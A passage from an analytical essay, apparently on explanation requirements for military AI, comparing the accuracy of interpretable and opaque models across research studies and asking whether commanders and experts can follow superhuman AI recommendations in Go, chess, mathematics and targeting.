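on noisy data. With a fifth of the outcomes reversed, the best models in the invented example, with risks of 5 and 8 per cent, would have risks of 23 and 24.8 per cent. The cost of interpretability falls from 3 points to 1.8, and more data would not bring it back up. But this is true only if the noise is in the world. If clerks entered a fifth of the records wrongly, the models still differ by 3 points when a commander uses them on real events.

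The evidence for the full path is mainly experimental. In 19 datasets, simpler model classes had a larger share of good models. When the researchers added noise to 12 datasets, the number of good small decision trees rose on average. They say they lack tight mathematical bounds linking noise to the size of the Rashomon set.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) says the argument depends on how noisy the problem is. Breiman concluded in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex models. Rudin replies that his examples were noisy problems and that he compared complex models with overly simple ones, such as straight-line formulas and trees built by a 1984 method that did not look for the best tree overall. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate on problems with little noise, such as computer vision and language. For example, whether an image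 contains a chair does not vary by chance.

Sorting military tasks by noise gives roughly the same division as sorting them by the amount of data. A forecast of whether a brigade will move tomorrow is noisy because the move depends on orders not yet written, fuel that may not arrive and a commander who may change plans, so a simple model may do about as well as any other. Identifying a tank in a clear image is not noisy. Smoke, camouflage and decoys make images noisier, but they reduce the opaque model's accuracy too.

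The drawback of a large Rashomon set is that equally accurate models can give different answers about the same case, and they can differ on more cases when the problem is noisier. A formula from Semenova and colleagues gives an upper limit on the average share of training cases on which two good models differ. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the limit is about 8 per cent if the best model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and 35 per cent if it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Two interpretable models with the same record might therefore give a commander different answers about tonight's crossing, each with a clear explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation of an opaque model describes only one of many equally good models, and that another training run could have produced one that works differently inside.

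### The cost of searching for a simple model

A good simple model may exist and still be very hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with rules made of three alternatives. An invented military example is to predict an attack if tanks are forward and the bridge is intact, or if the radios are silent and fuel has arrived, or if leave is cancelled and the river is low. An officer could read such a rule at a glance. But unless RP = NP, no method can reliably find accurate rules of this form in a reasonable time as the number of inputs grows. Most computer scientists believe that this equation, which concerns the difficulty of computing problems, is false.

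The search becomes easy if the developer gives up the short form. Any rule of this kind can also be written as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each requiring at least one of three facts to be true. With 30 yes-or-no facts and their opposites, there are 60 × 60 × 60, or 216,000, possible conditions. A program starts with all of them and crosses out each one that was false before at least one past attack. If a perfect rule exists, the remaining list will predict well given enough examples, but it may be thousands of lines long.

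In this example the interpretable set contains a perfect model, so requiring an interpretable model adds no approximation error, but finding that model takes more computing time. The longer form may need more examples, because the number grows with the cube of the number of facts instead of in proportion to it. An army with few records and a lot of computing power might reasonably choose the hard search for the interpretable model.

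These results describe the worst case, and real datasets are often easier. Rudin reports that specialised programs find optimal solutions to some of these problems in minutes or less. Semenova and colleagues suggest first running several standard learning methods, which takes little computation, to judge whether the search for a simple model is likely to succeed. If very different methods score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. The search is less promising if one opaque method scores far above the rest.

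### Interpretability as a matter of degree

Dziugaite and colleagues sort models into interpretable and opaque ones, which makes the mathematics easy but leaves out everything in between. They note that their scheme also leaves out differences between readers and the possibility of judging single predictions instead of whole models.

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with the depth of a decision tree, the largest number of questions needed to reach an answer. It proves that, for simple kinds of question, there are only three possibilities for how deep a tree must be to approximate a given classifier.

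The example of a ball can be pictured as a circular danger zone on a map, with a decision tree that classifies points as inside or outside it. If the tree can test only how far north a point is, it can never approximate the circle well, because points inside and outside the zone can be equally far north. If it can test which side of any straight line a point is on, it can approximate the circle as closely as desired, but the number of tests it needs grows without limit as the points concentrate near the edge. If no points ever fall in a strip around the zone, a polygon drawn through the strip separates inside from outside perfectly, so the tree needs only a fixed number of tests, however the points are otherwise distributed.

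If there is any general limit on the depth a decision tree needs for a given accuracy, then one fixed depth works for every accuracy. That depth could be 5 or 5,000, so the result doesn't guarantee an interpretable model. The theory also doesn't cover how much data and computing it takes to find the tree. Even a modest depth doesn't make a tree readable as a whole, because a tree with 10,000 leaves can be only about fourteen questions deep.

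Another option is to restrict only part of a model. An army might accept a network on the condition that its threat score never falls when an enemy unit comes closer, all else being equal. Kriuk (2026) proves in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* that such a condition never lowers the best achievable performance by more than removing the restricted input would. A model that ignores distance satisfies the condition, because its score never changes with distance. The best model that obeys the condition must therefore be at least as good as the best model that ignores distance.

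Kriuk tested this on 26,681 wildfire records, with conditions on how four weather variables could affect predicted severity. In one comparison, removing the weather variables lowered the score by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, while imposing the conditions lowered it by 0.018. The conditions had a small effect partly because the model also had each fire's location, which provided much of the same information. A developer can measure the ceiling on the loss before building the restricted model by comparing a network trained with the distance data to one trained without it. The ceiling does not apply when the model is required to be short, because a network that ignores distance can still be very large.

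## How interpretable models have compared with opaque ones

Theory does not settle premise 1, because it does not establish how large the accuracy gap is. Researchers have measured the gap many times, but mostly on tables of data, where each row is a case, such as a house, and each column is a fact about it, such as its floor area. On most tables, the best interpretable model comes close to the best opaque one or beats it, but on a few it falls far behind. These results can't be assumed to hold for images, language or military plans.

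### A risk score and a power grid

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 facts about the person. For comparison, Rudin presents a model that a computer program found in data from Broward County, Florida, by searching for the best short list of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

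- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its rates of correct predictions and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS.

This is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it looks. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison is therefore between a short, readable model and a long, secret one. Rudin also reports a more relevant result, that standard machine learning methods do no better than interpretable ones at predicting arrests, for many types of crime and definitions of reoffending.

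A long list of inputs also creates more chances for data-entry errors, which tests on clean records don't measure. If clerks get each entry wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. Soldiers filling in forms in the field may well make more mistakes than clerks.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, accounts of cables going back to the 1890s and records from a new manhole inspection programme. On one fixed version of the data, the learning methods differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team improved performance much more by reading the models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate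 models were short ones based on meaningful facts.

Rudin gives no figure for this improvement. The case shows that comparing models on a fixed dataset can leave out the largest gain. It doesn't show that only an interpretable model could have revealed the errors, because no second team tried to clean up the same data with an opaque model and post hoc explanations.

### Comparisons across many datasets

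An army can't tell from two cases how often an interpretable model would be less accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, a 2020 paper on the misuse of explanation methods, cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. Losing even a tenth of that power can matter. Suppose guessing is right half the time and the complex model is right 90 per cent of the time, a gain of 40 points. A simple model with nine tenths of that gain is right 86 per cent of the time, so it makes 14 mistakes per hundred cases instead of 10.

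Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp ran a larger comparison on 90 datasets. They limited the interpretable models to seven elements, such as seven rules, because people struggle to keep more than that in mind. The opaque models included small neural networks and random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. On almost 70 per cent of the datasets, an interpretable model "could be used without sacrificing accuracy", according to *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, INSEAD Knowledge's summary for managers.

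The summary overstates how well the interpretable models did. In the detailed results, the best opaque model scored higher than the best interpretable one on 69 per cent of the datasets. The difference was small on most of them, so the summary is right only if a small loss counts as no loss. On the other 31 per cent, the interpretable model did as well or better. The opaque model won by a very large margin on a few datasets, and the interpretable model won by a wide margin on a few others.

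This lopsided pattern matters more than either percentage. An army that required interpretable models everywhere would probably lose little on most of its tables but a great deal on a few, which an average would hide. In the study, opaque models tended to have a larger advantage when a straight line could not separate the categories well, and a smaller one when much of the data was irrelevant to the answer, which fits the theory about noise.

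Training the small models on the opaque model's predictions instead of the original records made them slightly more accurate on average, perhaps because the opaque model had filtered out some of the noise. An army could therefore use an opaque model during development and still give its officers a short list of rules.

The term "interpretable model" also covers methods of very different quality. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 216 real-world datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. The task was to predict a number in 137 of the datasets and to choose between two categories in the other 79.

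When predicting numbers, the methods ranked in a clear order, with the explainable boosting machine first. It learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. A reader can see from each curve, for example, how the predicted repair cost rises with a truck's mileage. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, was a close second, and ordinary linear formulas were among the worst. When predicting categories, the boosting machine had a slight advantage, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best on it, so a developer has to try several.

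A study that uses only a linear formula and a basic decision tree may therefore exaggerate how much performance developers lose by choosing an interpretable model. But Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another. Their ranking can help a developer choose which interpretable model to try first, though it doesn't show how far that model would trail an opaque one.

They also tested what happens when new cases differ from the training data. For numerical predictions, they removed a quarter of the range from training, such as the most expensive repairs, and tested the models on those cases. For predictions of categories, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. The top three methods for predicting numbers stayed on top. Decision trees and formulas with many combined terms fell in the ranking, while simpler formulas held up better. These changes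 are fairly mild by the standards of war. They alter how common or extreme an outcome is, whereas an enemy who starts using decoys changes what the inputs mean.

Interpretable models can also take longer to train. A method that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the standard method, which picks one question after another without looking ahead. The search produced much smaller trees, but they were no more accurate. The researchers capped each final training run at 300 seconds on a single processor core, so the extra time was only minutes for datasets of this size. Larger datasets would take longer.

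### Where opaque models keep a lead

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compared both kinds of model on seven datasets in *XNNTAB*. Their opaque models included XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The simple models were logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and a single decision tree. They also tested their own design, XNNTab, a neural network they describe as fully interpretable. The scores below range from 0 to 1, fall with both misses and false alarms, and weight every category equally.

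| Task | Records | Better simple model | XNNTab | XGBoost | Average features per XNNTab decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income level | 48,842 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 29 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 33 |
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3 |
| Type of forest | 581,012 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |
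| Phase of a gesture | 9,873 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 32 |
| Car rating | 1,728 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 27 |

XGBoost beat the better simple model on every dataset. The difference was between 1.5 and 4.2 points on five of them, but almost 10 points on the forest dataset and 19 on the gesture dataset. The simple model scored 0.448 on gestures and XGBoost scored 0.638, so a commander could hardly treat the simple model as a substitute. An explainable boosting machine might have narrowed these gaps, but the comparison did not include one.

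XNNTab closed nearly the whole gap on gestures but none of it on credit risk. It breaks the network's internal numbers into separate features, describes features with short rules such as "unmarried, aged 31 or under and without a degree", and predicts from a weighted sum of the features. The model is interpretable only in a very loose sense. Each rule is easy to read, but a prediction on the forest data involves 115 features on average. The rules are also approximate. One rule for income matches 76 per cent of the training records that strongly activate its feature, and another matches only 33 per cent. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and that some features have none.

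Meanwhile, opaque models for tables have improved. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents a new version of the pretrained network discussed in the previous section. The new version ranks first of 89 methods on a benchmark of 51 datasets and beats the best method that is not a pretrained network in 96 per cent of the tests. This win rate does not measure the margin, since a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by ten. The report's estimate of how much error could be reduced gives a better idea. Replacing a carefully tuned combination of XGBoost models with the best model for each dataset could cut error by an average of about 17 per cent, which is less than 2 percentage points if the combination gets 10 per cent of cases wrong.

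The comparison on 90 datasets used none of these newer networks, so it may understate what opaque models can now do. But the new networks don't always beat interpretable models. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares logistic regression, XGBoost and an earlier TabPFN-style network by the chance that each ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On a breast cancer dataset, the network scored 0.885, logistic regression 0.852 and XGBoost 0.773. On the newton_hema dataset, logistic regression had a perfect score and the network got 0.952. Scores on that dataset seem to move in steps of about 1/42, which suggests that the test set was tiny, so logistic regression's lead there could easily be luck.

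Armies also need models to work in places and periods that the training data did not cover. Prior Labs tested for this by holding out whole groups, such as a country or hospital, and by testing on later dates. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on these tests only for tables of up to 100,000 rows. When very large tables were included, other carefully tuned neural networks did best. The published rankings compare opaque models with one another, so they don't show whether an interpretable model would do better in new places or periods.

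The type of pattern in the data probably explains some of the large gaps. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that models which add up separate effects remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when many inputs matter only in combination. A truck near a river, radio silence and a moonless night may each mean little, but together they suggest a crossing. A model that adds one effect for each input can't represent this properly. Its designers can add a term for the combination, but with hundreds of inputs there are too many combinations for anyone to read.

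### Whether people understand interpretable models

So far "interpretable" has been a label for types of model. In *It’s Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understand the models with that label. They used two public datasets. One had 1,044 records of Portuguese students, and the task was to predict who would fail. The other had 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and the task was to predict which would sell for at least $645,000.

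They first compared overall accuracy, which was 89 per cent for XGBoost and 88 per cent for logistic regression on both datasets. But because a school can tutor only some of its students and a tax office can inspect only some houses, they also measured precision among the 25 per cent of cases that each model ranked highest. For students, the two models tied at 77 per cent. For houses, XGBoost reached 85 per cent and the best interpretable model, a decision tree, reached 78 per cent. At those rates, if each model chose 100 trucks for inspection, XGBoost would find 85 with faults and the decision tree 78. A one-point gap in overall accuracy can therefore hide a seven-point gap in the cases that people act on.

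For the user study they recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw two systems in random order, one opaque and one interpretable. There were four in total:

- a random forest with no further explanation
- the same random forest with SHAP, a post hoc method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs
- a linear formula, shown in full
- a decision tree, shown as a diagram

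Everyone also got an overview of the system, including a ranking of the inputs by overall importance. Participants then looked at a student or house and guessed what the model would predict. For a second case, they named the input that mattered most to the model overall. Finally, they answered a questionnaire about how well they understood the system and how confusing they found it.

Opaque and interpretable models, as groups, did not differ statistically significantly on either task, but individual systems did. Participants were best at anticipating the output of the random forest, without SHAP when the predictions were about students and with SHAP when they were about houses. They were worst at naming the most important input when they had the decision tree. Many chose the question at the top of the diagram or one at the bottom, even though the overview gave the right answer. A mechanic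 could make the same mistake with a tree whose first question is whether a vehicle has tracks but whose output depends mostly on oil temperature. Participants also rated the interpretable systems as more confusing.

Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information confused people. They compare the opaque model to a television, which people can operate without knowing how it produces a picture.

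The result is easy to overstate. Asking participants to name the most important input partly tested whether they had read the overview, and the researchers admit that the wording confused some people. Participants had nothing at stake and spent about ten minutes on the survey. The opaque model in the user study was the random forest, not the more accurate XGBoost, so the study doesn't show that people understood the most accurate model best. The random forest's precision matched that of the better of the interpretable systems shown to participants, at 70 per cent for students and 78 per cent for houses.

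The study undermines the assumption that people understand a model simply because it is of an interpretable type. A decision tree contains everything a reader needs to work out its answer, but the reader may still misread it. Someone may also correctly predict an opaque model's usual output without being able to follow how the model reaches it. This ability is useful, but it may fail in the unusual cases where the model goes wrong, and the study did not test whether participants could spot those cases.

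An army that bans opaque models may therefore give up some accuracy without its officers understanding any more than before. And critics of explanation can't assume that an officer with an opaque model knows nothing about what it will do. To find out how well its officers understand a model, the army would have to test them on the one they are going to use.

### Images, language and plans

Unlike the columns of a table, the individual pixels of a photograph mean nothing to a person. Even a short rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 would be useless, because the same tank appears in different pixels when the drone moves a metre. The model therefore has to build its own features, such as edges, wheels and shadows, and people find this part of a neural network the hardest to follow. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that an opaque model may sometimes be the only feasible option for generative AI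 and for tasks such as face detection and medical imaging.

Rudin thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy, even for images. In one approach, reasoning from cases, the model compares parts of a new image with parts of known examples. It might label a vehicle as a rocket launcher because its rear resembles the rear of a launcher in the training set. An analyst can check whether the two rears look alike, but a neural network normally still computes the resemblance. This approach makes one step of the process readable, which is much weaker interpretability than a list of three rules provides.

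An opaque image model may also be less accurate in use than in tests. Rudin describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which was a label for the equipment and unrelated to the patient's body. A military model might similarly learn to recognise a test range instead of launchers if all its photographs of launchers were taken there. A fair comparison with an interpretable model would have to test both on images taken elsewhere.

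Language raises the same difficulty, since a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Developers are working on language models with interpretability built in, but the results from tables don't show how much ability these models lose. A more modest approach is to turn text into columns, as Rudin's team did with the repair tickets in New York, and then give the columns to an interpretable model. This works for forecasting failures from tickets but not for writing a commander's briefing.

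Real military plans have no clear score, but games do, and chess comes closest to a direct comparison of interpretable and opaque models. In 2017 AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, which judged positions by rules that people had written and could read. This supports premise 1 for chess. But Stockfish already played far better than any person, and even with readable rules, it searched so many millions of positions that nobody could fully follow its choice of move either.

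### Which evidence applies to which military task

The results can be matched to military tasks by the type of data each one uses:

| Task | Data | Closest evidence | Likely cost of requiring an interpretable model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting vehicle breakdowns | Table of mileage, age and repairs | New York grid, large comparisons | Usually small |
| Forecasting unrest | Small, noisy table | Large comparisons, theory | Small, possibly none |
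| Scoring people as threats | Table of contacts and movements | COMPAS | Uncertain, possibly small |
| Recognising objects in images | Pixels | Little direct comparison | Probably large |
| Writing briefings | Text | Little direct comparison | Probably large |
| Recommending courses of action | Maps, forces, simulated outcomes | Games | Unknown |

The data can differ even within one row. A forecast based on a truck's mileage and repair history resembles the New York grid case. One based on raw vibration readings from the engine is closer to recognising gestures, where the simple models did badly. Engineers may be able to recover some of the lost performance by first turning the vibrations into meaningful quantities, such as the strength of the shaking at a particular engine speed.

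The third row matters most because the stakes are so high. The Israeli system Lavender, for example, has inputs much like those of a criminal risk score such as COMPAS, so the claim that such a system must be opaque to be accurate is far less plausible than the same claim about an image classifier. The comparison with COMPAS is limited, however, because courts eventually learn who was arrested again, whereas an army may never learn whether a person it killed was a fighter. Without reliable information of that kind, nobody can measure the accuracy of an interpretable model or an opaque one.

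Many recommendations also combine several of these tasks. In the bridge example, a neural network might find the vehicles in the drone images, while a readable table ranks the strikes. Premise 1 could then be true of finding the vehicles but false of ranking the strikes. Requiring an interpretable model for the whole chain would sacrifice the network's accuracy, but requiring one only for the ranking might reduce accuracy very little.

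## Whether people can follow recommendations better than their own

The comparisons of models measured average accuracy over many cases, but Hill and Blair worry about the single recommendation that beats anything the staff had thought of. For single recommendations, premise 1 means that the best plan for some decision rests on reasons people can't follow, and premise 2 means that no commander can follow a faithful explanation of that plan in time. In games, mathematics and a campaign of the American Civil War, a machine or a person came up with something that experts had missed or rejected.

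### Finding, following and checking

People can fail to find a good plan, fail to follow the reasons for it, or fail to check that it works. In the invented river example, the staff failed to find the best plan because no officer thought of striking the railway yard. If the network chose the yard because the brigade's only bridging equipment arrives there by train, an officer who heard this would understand it in seconds, but someone would still have to find out whether the equipment is there.

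Premises 1 and 2 are about what people can follow. An AI's superhuman skill at finding plans doesn't prove either premise, because people often follow ideas they would never have had themselves. For example, someone who can't solve a crossword clue can often see why the answer is right after looking it up.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Professionals rarely played there so early, because doing so lets the opponent take the territory between the stone and the edge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) write in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that the move completely surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to Hill and Blair, Go masters first dismissed it as a mistake, but it turned out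 to be correct and pivotal.

The masters at first misjudged the quality of the move, but that doesn't mean they couldn't understand it. Players could later explain that the stone gave up territory at the side in return for influence over the centre, though that may not be why AlphaGo played it. They couldn't confirm by hand that the trade was better than every alternative, because that means comparing far more continuations than a person can work through. So people had failed to find the move and had trouble checking it, but there is much less evidence that they couldn't follow it.

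Professional Go players made better moves after superhuman programs appeared, and they tried more moves that nobody had played before. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Better play is only indirect evidence that players understood the programs' moves, since a player can copy a move without knowing why it works.

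### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the question more directly by trying to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero.

They first had to get the ideas out of the network. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, and at each position its network produces a long list of internal numbers, *z*. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, that satisfies

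*v* · *z*(preferred, step *t*) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected, step *t*)

at every step *t*. In other words, whatever *v* measures is at least as strong all along the preferred line. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Out of all the lists that met the condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave only a few numbers in play. They call the result a concept.

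This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that fitted only a single position. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't already know it, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of them. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because those concepts didn't distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones. About 18 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a machine had already learned, and people might have understood some of the rejected ones, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn.

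Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first solved a set of puzzles built around three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, with no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
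| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each round had 12 or 16 puzzles, so these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 in total before and 24 out of 52 afterwards. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. There was no comparison group that studied unrelated positions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

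The grandmasters' comments are better evidence than their scores of whether people can follow recommendations. In one position, AlphaZero advanced a bishop, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to a square it could have reached in one move. The pawn's advance weakened the position around Black's king and made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square but, after seeing AlphaZero's line, explained that the detour was clever because it provoked the pawn. In puzzles on that concept, this grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four before studying the concept and in two of four afterwards.

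The lesson failed to teach another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a puzzle afterward. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

They also attribute superhuman play partly to new knowledge or new ways of combining old knowledge, which a person may be able to learn, and partly to raw computing power. People can't acquire that computing power, but the ideas it produces may still be teachable.

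These results show that experts can understand some recommendations that no expert would have made. They don't show that experts can understand every such recommendation, and these pupils were among the best chess players alive.

### What Sherman objected to

Hill and Blair's main historical example is weaker than Move 37. In 1863, after failing to take Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant decided to leave his supply depots behind, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought an enemy would gladly spend a year manoeuvring Grant into such a trap. Sherman obeyed anyway, and Vicksburg fell.

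Sherman could hardly have made this objection without understanding the plan. He knew the route, the missing supply line and the position of the enemy. He disagreed with Grant about what would happen to an army in that situation, and he was wrong. Grant's plan would have satisfied the explanation rule in premise 3. A commander in Sherman's place might still have rejected the plan because he disagreed with it, but the rule would not have caused the rejection.

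A fuller explanation might even have helped. The plan assumed that the army could feed itself from the countryside and move fast enough to fight the two enemy forces separately. Sherman could have examined either assumption, but he would have had little to examine in a bare recommendation to march.

### Proofs people can read and a proof nobody can

Mathematics is a stronger test, because in 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve for decades.

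One was the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns functions built from polynomials, which are sums and products of variables and ordinary numbers. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always undo the first. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample from the language model Claude Fable 5. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* reproduces it. The function turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three new ones:

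- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The function's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends both (½, −3, 26) and (−½, 3, 26) to (−1, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand in a few minutes. A function that sends two points to the same place can't be undone, so the conjecture is false. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that the original version, with only two variables, remains open.

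This answer was very hard to find and is easy to check, but checking it doesn't explain why such a function exists. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, said that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing". A commander could similarly have a plan that passes every test the staff can think of but whose underlying idea nobody understands.

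Anthropic's answer to the invariant subspace problem, published in December, includes the reasoning behind it. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. It is whether every such rule on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, provided the rule limits how far it stretches things. The proof shows that the answer is no by building a rule with no such part. CHIP's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the method. The method starts with finite-dimensional spaces and rules that send every point to zero after enough repetitions. It then links larger and larger spaces together, with small adjustments at each stage, so that the rules approach a limit on the infinite-dimensional space.

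According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic credits the claimed counterexample to an internal Claude model, and the company's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. A version in the proof-checking language Lean also passed three separate checking programs. The paper presenting the argument is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). Experts had failed to find this argument for decades, but they could follow it once they had it in front of them.

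Mathematicians usually want more from a proof than to be able to follow it. A mathematician can accept every line and still not know where else the idea is useful. That is a serious loss for mathematics, but a commander needs this deeper understanding less, because the rule in premise 3 only requires the commander to follow the case for one plan on one night.

The Riemann hypothesis offers the best evidence for the opposing view, that machines can produce arguments too long for any person to read. In November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, accompanied by millions of lines of Lean. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Mathematicians may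 eventually find a shorter proof, but nobody can follow this one in full now. Mathematicians can rely on such a proof because a program checks every step.

### What changes in war

War has no such program, and it lacks the fixed rules and clear results that let AlphaZero learn from its own games. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that machines may replace human decision-makers where problems are well defined and data is plentiful, but that military problems are usually ambiguous and reliable data is sparse. It adds that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem. Salisbury's *Warbots* (2021) likewise argues that winning a war isn't like winning a game, where the aim is fixed in advance. This argument doesn't depend on Salisbury's claim that machines lack true creativity, which looks dated after the mathematics of 2026.

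Some games are closer to war than chess is. In StarCraft II, for example, both sides act at the same time and see only part of the map. Hill and Blair mention AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that mastered the game with strategies that top players found extremely unusual. But the game still has fixed rules and a winner, and a program can play it repeatedly.

A critic of explanation requirements could therefore fairly object that the grandmasters and the five-page proof prove little about commanders, but the same objection applies equally to Move 37, the critics' favourite example. If skill at games doesn't carry over to war, there is less reason to expect brilliant plans from AI that commanders can't understand.

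Explanations are also more valuable when there is no reliable check. A mathematician can accept a proof unread if a trusted program has approved it, but a commander who can't test a plan before carrying it out has to examine its assumptions about the enemy, the terrain and the supplies, and needs the reasons behind the plan to find them.

### Time to learn and time to decide

The objection about time is stronger. The grandmasters had spent their lives on the game and had a fixed period for study, but they still missed more than half the puzzles afterwards. A commander with twenty minutes to decide may not be able to learn an unfamiliar idea, even one they could learn with more time.

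But much of the learning can happen before the operation. Suppose a staff spends three days of an exercise questioning the network in the river example and notices that it often selects an enemy's bridging equipment over the crossings. On the night of the operation, someone can explain the recommendation just by saying that the equipment is at the railway yard. Without the exercise, the same explanation might take an hour of questions. Chess players already study with programs before a game and then play without them, and the grandmasters in the experiment applied what they had learned to positions they hadn't seen.

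Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would respond. Officers could do the same with a planning system in peacetime, asking what the enemy would do if the officers struck the bridge after all.

Preparation only works for ideas that recur, so it helps least with a plan unlike anything in the exercises, which is the kind that interests Hill and Blair. It also goes out of date if the enemy adapts or the military replaces its model. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible when the plan is of a new kind and the commander has only minutes to decide, and much less plausible when the plan is of a familiar kind.

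### Where the Maven staffing figure comes from

Supporters of military AI often cite the claim that, with the Maven Smart System, about 20 people now do work that took more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If so, it matters a great deal whether the gain comes from better reasoning.

The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The report states that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in exercises with Maven, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. It is based on interviews with unnamed people between June 2023 and February 2024 and on a visit to one exercise. It doesn't define performance or give a method for comparing an exercise with a war.

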